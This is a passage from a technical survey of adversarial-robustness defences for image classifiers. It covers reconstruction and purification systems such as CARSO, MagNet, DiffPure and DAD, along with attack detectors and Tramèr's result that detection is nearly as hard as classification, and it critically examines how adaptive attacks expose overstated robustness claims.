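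The accuracy with voting could equally mean that the vote keeps the attack from finding perturbations that would work. The voting and averaging versions use the same decoder and classifier. With averaging, the attack succeeds on almost every image, so the decoder has made a classifier with 67.73% robust accuracy far easier to fool. All eight reconstructions also depend on the same internal values, so a perturbation that changes the average probably changes most of them. Voting then seems unlikely to recover the right label for three images in four.

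A transfer test could settle much of this. The attacker would compute perturbations against the averaging version, where the gradients clearly work, and run the resulting images through CARSO with its usual vote. If CARSO still misclassified most of them, its high score would reflect a failed attack. The paper does not report such a test.

The formula suggests how gradients could fail. In the example without an attack, the totals are 60.3 and 8.2, so the probability of dog is about e⁻⁵², or 2 × 10⁻²³. With eight reconstructions and cat scores of 5, the cat total would be almost 1,200, and a computer would round the probability of dog to exactly zero, leaving the usual loss with no gradient. AutoAttack's second loss cancels out multiplication by a constant, but not an exponential. Even when the gradient is not zero, a reconstruction with a score of 6 has about 20 times the influence of one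 with a score of 3, so a few random draws can dominate the attack's direction.

With a majority count in place of its vote, CARSO scored 66.98% on CIFAR-100. The paper rightly calls this result untrustworthy, because a count has no useful gradient and more than 99% of the gradients that AutoAttack computed were zero or invalid. CARSO's own vote scored 66.65%, only a third of a point lower.

The adversarially trained classifier also matters less than expected. With ordinary classifiers both supplying the internal values and labelling the reconstructions, the system was 73.1% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.7% accurate under attack. An ordinary classifier alone scores close to zero under attack, so the decoder and the vote would have to provide nearly all of this robustness. With an ordinary classifier supplying the internal values and a robust one labelling the reconstructions, robust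 accuracy was 79.8%, higher than for the standard design. This is surprising because an attack can drastically change an ordinary classifier's internal values, which should make them less useful to the decoder.

The CARSO paper gives several reasons to trust its main result. The whole system is differentiable, so the attacker does not need BPDA. AutoAttack's diagnostics found no problem, which is evidence against gradients being exactly zero on most images, but not against their being misleading. A second attack on CIFAR-10, with 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step, left accuracy at 76.89%, close to the 76.13% under AutoAttack. However, both attacks follow gradients through the same vote, so any fault in it would affect both.

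The paper also tested a budget of 0.95, which lets the attacker replace nearly the whole image. Accuracy fell below 4.7% on CIFAR-10, below 1% on CIFAR-100 and to about zero on TinyImageNet, all below chance. This test is worth running because a defence that blocked gradients completely might fail it, but it is not very demanding. Even with poor gradients, an attack can push accuracy below chance by trying a hundred heavily distorted images and keeping any that the system misclassifies, whereas at 8/255 the attacker needs a precise direction.

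The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences leaves out Square Attack, its gradient-free attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which examines flaws in the evaluation of another defence, lists running at least one gradient-free attack and one hard-label attack (which uses only the predicted label) among the recommended checks. The CARSO paper doesn't report results for either kind of attack.

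*TARO* (2026) re-tested CLIPure, a purifier with a similarly high score. CLIPure had 91.1% robust accuracy when the attack received incomplete gradients, but 0.0% when it received the full gradient. CARSO does not have the same flaw, because the problem lay in CLIPure's inner optimisation loop and CARSO has no such loop. A journal version of the CARSO paper came out in 2025, but no independent re-evaluation seems to have appeared. Until one does, it is better to treat CARSO's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet scores as not yet tested by a proper attack than as records.

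### An autoencoder inside adversarial training

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, train the classifier on reconstructed images. They first train an autoencoder on clean images, then run adversarial training on the combined system, updating only the classifier. AToP does the reverse. Li and colleagues' approach should avoid one weakness of simple stacking, because the classifier learns from the same kind of image it will later receive. They also apply the idea to adversarial distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger robust one.

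The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 look very strong. The last two columns use perturbations that Li and colleagues computed with AutoAttack on other networks and then transferred.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Transferred from ResNet-34 | Transferred from VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 58.7% | 53.5% | 48.5% | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| With autoencoder | 82.3% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 64.0% | 66.6% |

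With the autoencoder in place, AutoAttack hardly lowers accuracy, and one step of FGSM lowers it more than either of the stronger attacks. Perturbations computed on a different network lower it far more still. Athalye and colleagues list both results as signs that an attack is broken. Against the transferred attacks, which do work, the autoencoder raises accuracy by two points in one case and lowers it by almost one in the other.

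Li and colleagues write that the attacker must not discover the autoencoder, because an attack on the autoencoder and classifier together would make the defence much less effective. The AutoAttack figures therefore seem to come from perturbations computed without the autoencoder. Most of the field uses white-box rules, under which the attacker would know about the autoencoder.

Li and colleagues propose two ways to preserve the secret. The defender can train many autoencoders from different random starting points and use one at random, so the attacker does not know which to target. If the attacker finds out which one is in use, the defender can switch to a spare without retraining the classifier. However, if the autoencoders are similar enough for the classifier to work with any of them, an attacker could probably train a similar one and use it to compute perturbations that work against the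 rest.

The autoencoder is also too simple to have learned much about what natural images look like. For CIFAR-10, it has three layers with three small filters each, or about 250 parameters in total. It can blend neighbouring pixels and mix colours, but it cannot recognise objects. Yet when Li and colleagues added the autoencoder to a classifier distilled without adversarial examples, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 1.9% to 77.7%. This increase is more likely to come from an attack that ignores the autoencoder than from the autoencoder projecting inputs onto the set of natural images.

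### Compared with the best adversarial training alone

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the CARSO paper's comparison had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. By 2026, the top model in Bunzel's comparison had reached 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. CARSO's robust accuracy of 76.1% is less than a point higher, its clean accuracy is almost seven points lower, and it needs nine classifier passes per image. The stacked systems that Hwang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 reached at most 57.2% robust accuracy, although they used older and weaker classifiers.

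The margins on the harder datasets are much wider. When the CARSO paper was under review, the best robust accuracy from adversarial training alone was 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and 31.3% on TinyImageNet, compared with CARSO's 66.7% and 53.6%. CARSO could still be ahead even if its figures contained a large error, but an error as large as CLIPure's would eliminate its lead.

AutoAttack is also a better test of an adversarially trained classifier than of a reconstruction defence. A single network without random steps has exact gradients, and the standard version of AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack as well. Dou and colleagues warn that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers because obfuscated gradients make it less effective. CARSO avoids some of this difficulty by using a simpler decoder, but its vote may reintroduce it.

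It is also unclear how much CARSO would improve the strongest CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, because the paper does not report a version built on the best adversarially trained model for either dataset. CARSO used the best classifier in the comparison only on TinyImageNet. With two weaker CIFAR-10 classifiers, it raised robust accuracy from 60.8% to 70.7% and from 62.8% to 73.4%, gains slightly larger than the 8.4 points in the main experiment.

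## Reconstruction with a detector

CARSO passes every image through its decoder, attacked or not, and loses between five and nine points of clean accuracy. A detector could avoid much of this kind of loss by picking out the images that need reconstruction. It could also reject images that the reconstructor is unlikely to repair.

Some systems reject the images that their detector flags and may reconstruct the rest. Others reconstruct the flagged images and send the rest straight to the classifier. In both, the reconstructor can also serve as the detector. For example, Jalal and colleagues' Robust Manifold Defense rejects images with a large reconstruction error.

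### How detection and repair rates combine

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 95% of clean images correctly and no attacked ones. With a reconstructor in front, it labels 85% of clean images and 70% of attacked ones correctly, so the repair rate is 70%. A detector flags 90% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. We assume for now that the detector's mistakes are independent of which images the reconstructor can repair.

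| System | Clean, correct label | Attacked, correct label | Attacked, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct everything | 85.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Reconstruct only flagged images | 94.5% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Reject flagged images, leave the rest alone | 90.3% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Reject flagged images, reconstruct the rest | 80.8% | 7.0% | 90.0% |

If the system reconstructs only flagged images, its clean accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 85% = 94.5%, and its accuracy on attacked images is 0.9 × 70% = 63%. Compared with reconstructing every image, using the detector recovers nearly all the lost clean accuracy but lowers accuracy on attacked images by seven percentage points.

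The system in the last row handles 97% of attacked images if a rejection counts as a success, but only 7% if a correct label is required, so it can look like the best defence or one of the worst. When attacks are rare, rejections also fall mostly on honest users. With one attack per hundred inputs, about 85% of the rejected images are clean.

All these figures are calculated for a fixed detection rate, but an attacker who knows about the detector can lower that rate. If it falls to 20%, the system that reconstructs only flagged images labels 14% of attacked images correctly. A perturbation can succeed against that system either by avoiding the detector and fooling the bare classifier, or by triggering the detector and still fooling the classifier after reconstruction. If a system instead rejects flagged images and reconstructs the rest, the perturbation has to both avoid the detector and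 fool the classifier after reconstruction, which is harder.

Chen and Xu (2024), in *Robust and Efficient Adversarial Defense in SNNs via Image Purification and Joint Detection*, use the reconstruction only for flagged images. They work with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. Their detector flags an image if the reconstructor changes any colour value by more than a threshold. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 5% of clean images, 96% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and all images from four other attacks. Adding the detector raised clean accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2% and lowered accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 83.7% to 80.0%.

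Chen and Xu's CIFAR-100 results show that detection and repair are not independent. The detector missed 5% of Carlini–Wagner images, and accuracy under that attack fell by 4.2 points, from 56.3% to 52.1%. The reconstructor would therefore have repaired most of the missed images, although it repaired only 56% overall. This is probably because the smallest perturbations are the hardest to detect and the easiest to remove. Chen and Xu do not report an attack designed to keep the reconstructor's changes below the detection threshold.

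### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) first paired a detector with a reconstructor, in *MagNet*. They meant the detector to catch large perturbations and the reconstructor to remove small ones. MagNet therefore rejects an image if any of its detectors flags it, and otherwise passes it through an autoencoder, called the reformer, before classification.

MagNet's simplest detectors measure the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on clean images, and flag an image if its error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen use both l1 and l2 errors, because l2 is more sensitive to large changes in a few pixels and l1 to small changes spread over many. They set each threshold on clean validation images to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen level.

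Another detector compares the classifier's output on the image with its output on the reconstruction. Reconstruction should barely affect the label probabilities of a clean image, but it may greatly change those of an attacked image, even when few pixels change. The detector measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. The difference can be too small to detect when the classifier gives one label a probability close to 1 both times. Meng and Chen therefore divide the classifier's scores by a constant greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities.

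MagNet handled more than 99% of attacked MNIST images correctly for nine of the ten attacks tested. This figure counts rejections as successes, so it is not comparable with the robust accuracy of a system that must label every image. In these tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer, every resulting image fooled it.

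MagNet's designers considered some vulnerability unavoidable, since a classifier and its defence together form a new classifier that still makes mistakes. They proposed making the defence unpredictable instead. MagNet trains several autoencoders together, with a loss that rewards different outputs, and picks one at random for each image. Against an attacker who knew everything except the parameters, this raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from zero to 80%. The approach works only if attacks on one autoencoder fail on the others. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017) rejected MagNet's claims within months.

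### Measuring the reconstructor's first step

A reconstructor that works in many steps offers a cheaper score than the full reconstruction error, namely the size of its first step. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, train a network s(x) to estimate the gradient of the log-density of images, which points towards more probable images. Their purifier repeats

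x ← x + α · s(x),

with a step size α that adapts as it goes. The length of s(x) should be small for a clean image, which is already near a peak of the density, and larger for an attacked one. Yoon and colleagues found that the two kinds of image do have different distributions of this length.

A detector is useful here because the purifier resists attacks much better if it first adds noise, but the noise damages clean images. An undefended classifier was 95.8% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Purification lowered this to 90.6% without noise and to 86.1% with noise of standard deviation 0.25. An attack that estimates gradients from queries alone reduced accuracy to 47.6% without noise and 80.8% with it. Skipping purification for images with a small s(x) would avoid adding noise to most clean images.

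Yoon and colleagues tested a version with detection on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with everyday damage such as fog and blur. Detection raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.0%. Accuracy on images with weather effects rose from 78.0% to 84.3%, close to the undefended classifier's 86.2%, but accuracy on blurred images fell from 75.5% to 71.8%. The damage was not designed to evade the detector, so the test measures how much unnecessary purification the detector prevents but provides little evidence about security.

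They also tried an attack that fools the classifier while keeping s(x) small. Accuracy was 70.6% under this attack and 69.7% under plain BPDA. However, the purifier processed every image in that test, whereas an attacker facing the detector could attack the classifier without the purifier.

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, use a similar score from a different generator. They take pairs of an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁, and train a network v to predict the direction from one to the other at any point along the straight line between them:

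v(xₜ, t) ≈ x₁ − x₀, where xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.

Purification starts at t = 0 and follows v to t = 1. At t = 0, a perfect network would output the attacker's perturbation with its sign reversed, so the output's length would equal the size of the attack, or zero for a clean image. Collaert and colleagues train with attack budgets from zero upwards, so the network also learns to leave nearly clean images alone.

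In preliminary experiments by Collaert and colleagues, this score detected PGD attacks almost perfectly, even small ones, but the attacker did not know about the defence. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) classifies attackers by whether they have zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector, and this attacker had zero. An attacker with perfect knowledge could look for perturbations for which the network produces a short v. Collaert and colleagues found that every purifier they tested, including their own, lost much of its robustness once the attacker had full access to the purifier and the classifier.

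### Detecting attacks from the latent code

An attacker who can differentiate through an autoencoder can also keep its reconstruction error small. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, therefore add a second measurement, taken from the autoencoder's latent code z. They fix one centre cₖ in the latent space for each class and train the autoencoder, on clean images only, to place each image's code near the centre of its class. This adapts a method of anomaly detection called deep support vector data description, or DSVDD. The detector's score is

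min over k of ‖z − cₖ‖² + β‖x − x̂‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and β sets the weight of the reconstruction error. A classifier trained on reconstructions then labels the images that pass.

Matsumura and colleagues count an attacked image as a success if the system either detects it or labels it correctly. Their best version, with a variational autoencoder, succeeded on 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker did not have full knowledge and on 30.3% under white-box PGD. Defense-VAE, an earlier reconstructor without a detector, scored 0.7% in the white-box test. Another reconstructor, AdMVAE, scored 37.7%, although its random sampling may have made the attack less effective. Matsumura and colleagues also used attacked images, including white-box ones, to choose the detection threshold, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic.

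They then let the attacker try to avoid the detector as well. This weakened the perturbations, and the classifier labelled more of the images correctly. A combined defence is meant to create this trade-off. But the formula leaves a way around it, because it uses the distance to the nearest centre, whatever that centre's class. A perturbation that moves the code of a cat to the dog centre gets a low score for that term. The detector is best suited to attacks that stop between the classes.

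### DAD: comparing batches of images

A single image may give too little evidence of a subtle attack. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *One Stone, Two Birds*, compare a whole batch of images with a batch of clean ones. Their method, distributional-discrepancy-based adversarial defence (DAD), uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel k(a, b), a function that gives the similarity of two images. For clean images X and X′ and test images Z and Z′,

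MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)].

MMD² is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the average similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If all three averages are 0.9, MMD² is zero. With a characteristic kernel, the true MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

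Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) describe the system in detail in *DDAD*, an earlier version of the paper. Their kernel combines a Gaussian function of the pixel differences with the similarity of the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They train it on clean and attacked images to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation, so that it separates the two groups as reliably as possible.

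The trained statistic has two uses. To train the denoiser, Zhang and colleagues take attacked images, add noise of standard deviation 0.25 and minimise

MMD²(clean images, denoised images) + 0.01 × classification loss.

At test time, the statistic compares 100 incoming images with a batch of clean images held back from training. If it is below a threshold, all 100 go straight to an ordinary classifier. Otherwise all 100 go through the denoiser first.

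The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. For adversarial training, the table reports the most robust model in the comparison.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 94.2% | 67.5% | 78.6% | 53.9% |
| Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 42.2% |
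| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 85.7% | 33.5% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 35.0% |

The figures for adversarial training come from AutoAttack. The others come from PGD with gradients averaged over 20 draws, with 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps on ImageNet. Under l2 attacks of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DAD scored 84.4%, less than one percentage point above Lee and Kim's purifier.

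With DAD's denoiser applied to every batch, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.1% and robust accuracy was 71.8%. As in the worked example, adding the detector raised clean accuracy, by nine points, and lowered robust accuracy, by four. DAD's robust accuracy therefore comes from the denoiser, and the detector reduces the accuracy lost by denoising clean images.

### The attack used to test DAD

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for the whole system. At each step it computes the statistic, checks whether the batch would go through the denoiser, and takes the gradient along that path. However, the algorithm printed in *DDAD* moves the images in the direction that increases

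MMD² + 0.01 × classification loss.

To evade the detector, an attacker should lower the first term. As printed, the attack raises it, which makes the batch easier to detect, and gives only a small weight to the classifier's mistakes. If the attack was run as printed, it did not properly test either the detector or the denoiser.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 53.75% at every tested threshold up to 0.025 and 0.46% at every tested threshold from 0.030 upwards. The attacked batches must have scored between those two values, so at the higher thresholds they reached the classifier without denoising. The main experiments used a threshold of 0.020, so an attacker who lowered the scores by a third, without weakening the perturbations too much, could expect to reduce accuracy to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues do not report such an attack.

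The CIFAR-10 results are similarly odd. Under l2 attacks, robust accuracy was 73.4% at thresholds up to 0.10 and 84.4% at 0.50 and above. A higher threshold lets more batches skip the denoiser, which should not help against an attack that fools the bare classifier. The perturbations may have targeted the denoiser rather than the classifier.

DAD improved accuracy less when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary classifier with adversarially trained ones. With batches of 25 or 50 fully attacked images, it raised the accuracy of four such classifiers by one to four points, to at most 51.4%. These classifiers were much less accurate on clean images, which explains part of the difference from 67.5%. But the small gains are also similar to those in the previous section, where purifiers only slightly improved classifiers that were already robust.

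### What DAD's theorem allows one to infer

Zhang and colleagues support DAD with a theorem about classification into two classes. Let the risk R of a classifier be the share of images it gets wrong, and measure the difference between the clean distribution C and the attacked distribution A by

d₁(C, A) = 2 × the largest value of |P_C(B) − P_A(B)| over all sets B of images.

If the attack never changes an image's true label, then

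R on attacked images ≤ R on clean images + d₁(C, A).

To prove the theorem, let B be the set of images the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's risk on either distribution is the probability of B under that distribution, and these two probabilities differ by at most half of d₁. So the theorem holds, even with d₁/2 in place of d₁.

Zhang and colleagues argue from this theorem that an attacker cannot both avoid detection and fool the classifier. To get past the detector, the attacker has to make attacked images resemble clean ones as a group. That reduces the distance between the two distributions, and by the theorem a smaller distance means a lower risk. They suggest that this helps to explain why such detectors withstand adaptive attacks.

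The bound cannot support that argument if d₁ is large. The distance ranges from 0 to 2 and a risk cannot exceed 1, so the printed bound is uninformative once d₁ reaches 1, and even the sharper version is uninformative at d₁ = 2. Also, d₁ measures overlap between distributions, not how far images have moved. Suppose that clean data consist of the points 0 and 1, equally common and from different classes, and that an attack moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. The clean and attacked points do not overlap, so d₁ is 2, its maximum. It would still be 2 if the attack had moved them by only 0.001. Attacked photographs probably overlap very little with natural ones because they contain faint artificial patterns.

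A small MMD also does not imply a small d₁. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), MMD² between the clean and attacked points in this example is only about 0.004. Yet a classifier could be right at 0 and 1 but wrong at 0.1 and 0.9, which would give it a risk of 0 on clean data and 1 on attacked data. The theorem still holds in this case. A kernel trained to separate the two groups would give a larger MMD, but an attacker who knows the kernel can look for perturbations that keep the MMD small. An estimate from 100 images also has sampling error, which hides small differences.

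The theorem does not directly justify the training of the denoiser either. A denoiser that turned every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat could leave the overall distribution unchanged while making every label wrong. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that true labels stay the same. That assumption holds for small perturbations, but a denoiser may make larger changes that break it, so the training includes a classification loss to prevent them.

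### Mixed batches and single images

DAD makes one decision for a whole batch, so the treatment of each image depends on the others in the batch. Zhang and colleagues tested batches in which only some images were attacked. Accuracy over all images was 91.2% with 10% attacked, 81.8% with 30%, 77.8% with 50% and 67.5% with 100%. They explain that a batch with few attacked images is usually treated as clean, while one with many goes through the denoiser.

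Accuracy is surprisingly high when 10% of the images are attacked. If the clean images kept their usual accuracy of 94.2%, about 65% of the attacked images must have been labelled correctly, even though most of those batches apparently skipped the denoiser. An attack at 8/255 normally makes an undefended classifier mislabel almost every image, so these perturbations were probably not aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who did aim at it could hide ten attacked images among 90 clean ones. Nearly all ten would be misclassified, but overall accuracy would still be about 85%.

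Many systems also receive one image at a time, but DAD's accuracy on clean images became stable only with batches of about 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest queuing images until a batch is full, which adds little delay where images arrive quickly. However, in a shared queue, an attacker could mix single attacked images with other people's clean ones, or send many obviously attacked images so that everyone's images go through the denoiser and clean accuracy drops from 94% to about 85%. DAD seems better suited to another use that Zhang and colleagues propose, cleaning a dataset before fine-tuning a model on it.

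*USAD* (ICML 2026) assumes that a batch may contain an unknown mixture of clean and attacked images, and replaces MMD in the batch test with two other statistics. The first compares how widely the images' features are spread. The second compares the covariance of the features after adding Gaussian noise to the images, because attacked images tend to be less stable under noise. In the example above, the attack reduces the standard deviation of the points from 0.5 to 0.4, which is much easier to see than an MMD² of 0.004. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods against various attacks. Its test could replace MMD in a system like DAD, although USAD itself does no reconstruction.

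### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification. The result covers any system that outputs either a label or a rejection, including one that reconstructs images first. Such a system is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects it or gives the correct label.

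From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 of the input for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search will always find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of the input and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the input, and so at most ε from x. The system has accepted it, so its label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

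Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy.

Neither construction is practical, since an exact search over all nearby images is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr uses the result to judge whether claims of robust detection are plausible. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and it needs extra computation only at inference. Nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust by adding computation at inference, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by a shortage of training data. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 should therefore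 be as surprising as a claim of 90% without rejection at 4/255.

Papers on detectors usually report error rates instead of robust accuracy. Tramèr converts them with

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + clean error).

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a clean error of 5%, missed 19% of l2 attacks of size 4 and raised false alarms on 20% of clean images. These rates imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at size 2, whereas the best classifier he knew of had 10%. He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The table shows four of their claims.

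| Dataset and attack budget | Detector's claim | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Only the CIFAR-10 claim at 8/255 is plausible by this standard. Most of the 14 papers had tested their defences against fixed attacks that did not account for the detector, and later attacks completely broke many of them.

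The same check applies to newer detectors. If Chen and Xu's system rejected the images it flags on CIFAR-10, its false alarm rate of 5%, missed attack rate of up to 4% and clean error of about 7% would imply a robust accuracy of at least 84% at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% at 4/255. Classifiers have improved since, so the claim could be true, but it would be surprising if a simple threshold on pixel changes reached that level. Matsumura and colleagues' 30.3% is not suspect in this way. DAD flags batches rather than images and always returns a label, so the reduction cannot be used to check it directly.

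The theorem applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, which include the usual norms but not the size of an adversarial patch. It also cannot prove that a particular claim is false, since the claim might be a real breakthrough. Tramèr argues that researchers who make such a claim should acknowledge that it would be a breakthrough and expect the same scrutiny as a breakthrough in classification.

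### Certificates for systems that may reject

Tramèr made a cleaner comparison with certified figures, using an efficient CIFAR-10 detector published by Sheikholeslami and colleagues in 2021 and a classifier from 2020. With rejections of attacked images counted as successes, the detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The classifier had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The option to reject thus doubled the budget for about the same certified accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

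A certified classifier can replace the intractable search in the construction of a detector. The system rejects every input that it cannot certify up to ε/2. If it accepts both a clean image and an attacked version at most ε away, the classifier must give both the same label, because the point halfway between them lies within both certified radii.

This gives a way to combine denoising with detection and prove a guarantee for the result. If Carlini and colleagues' one-step diffusion system rejected every input with a certified l2 radius below 0.25, its high-probability guarantee would cover attacks up to 0.5 on 76.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 63.0% without rejection. The 76.7% is the system's certified accuracy at 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the guarantee would cover attacks up to 1.0 on 63.0% of images instead of 32.1%.

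The system also rejects clean images. With the cut-off at 0.25, it would accept and correctly label only 76.7% of them, compared with 88.1% for the smoothed classifier at its lowest noise level. It would need thousands of noisy copies of each input to decide whether to accept it, and an attacker could make it reject any image without violating the guarantee.

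## What attacks designed against these defences have found

Failed attacks are the only evidence that a system without a certificate is robust. Many early reconstruction defences had high accuracy under their designers' own attacks and lost most of it when other researchers attacked the whole system. Diffusion reconstructors have held up better, but their scores have also fallen as attacks have improved.

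### What an attack can prove

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to disprove a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing a defence with attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. If the strongest attack tried so far leaves 60% of images correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be zero.

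The limit becomes tighter if the tester picks the best attack for each image. Suppose that two attacks each fool 30% of the images, with no overlap. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can use both leaves only 40%. The figure to report is therefore

average over images x of [ min over attacks a of correct(a(x)) ],

where correct is 1 if the system labels the attacked image correctly and 0 if it does not.

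A failed attack may only mean that the attacker's optimisation got stuck. For example, the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality was not proposed as a defence, but its designers tested it with an attack meant to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score low. The attack never succeeded, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that the score's gradient was a poor guide for the attack, because the score depends on an input's nearest neighbours, which change as the input moves. Their high-confidence adversarial examples, described earlier, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 2% at an l-infinity budget of 0.015, and the detector classified 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

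The adaptive attacks that designers run against their own defences have often been too weak. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, notes that in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already undergone adaptive evaluation.

The result of a successful attack also applies only to the version of the defence that the attacker tested. Athalye and colleagues, for instance, attacked a version of PixelDefend that used a newer generative model than the original, because a trained copy was available.

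### MagNet, Defense-GAN and other early cases

MagNet's reformer is an ordinary autoencoder, which is a smooth function. Athalye and colleagues, citing Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on MagNet, explain that an attacker can often defeat a smooth reconstructor by computing the gradient through the reconstructor and classifier together. MagNet gave little protection against this kind of attack.

Defense-GAN was harder to attack because it reconstructs an image by a long search. Samangouei and colleagues had tried to differentiate through every step of it. Their strongest attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, but it fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images and the best version on less than 5%. An attack without a limit should always succeed, so these low rates were a sign that the gradients were useless.

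Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by looking for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z)),

where the loss is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets its weight. This requires a gradient through the generator only once per step. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average l2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. A version of Defense-GAN with a perfect search would return these images unchanged and would therefore have an accuracy of 0%.

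The real search often missed these images, as the section on projection explained. BPDA reduced the defence's accuracy to 55%, with distances of up to about 4.0. Jalal and colleagues later reduced it to 3% at about the same distance, so 55% was only a loose upper limit on the defence's accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences, all from one 2018 conference, whose papers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

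One of the six defences used image quilting, which rebuilds each photograph from small patches of clean images. Its designers had reported more than 60% accuracy for their strongest versions and credited random choices hidden from the attacker. An attack using BPDA, with gradients averaged over many random draws, reduced accuracy to zero and made the classifier give whichever label the attacker chose.

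Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training proved less robust than adversarial training alone. The encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, a step that has no useful gradient. The combination's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% under perturbations of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. There was a sign of this weakness in their own results, where perturbations transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack had.

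### Why diffusion reconstructors looked stronger than they were

DiffPure adds fresh noise to every input, so a gradient computed for one noise draw may be misleading for the next. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the number of draws, using attacks computed on a simpler diffusion reconstructor. With one draw per step, the attack fooled DiffPure on 49.0% of ImageNet images at 4/255. With five draws it succeeded on 63.6%, and with ten on 67.4%. Ten draws did not fit in memory together, so they took 21 minutes per image, compared with about two minutes for five. A tester who used one draw to save time would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 18 points.

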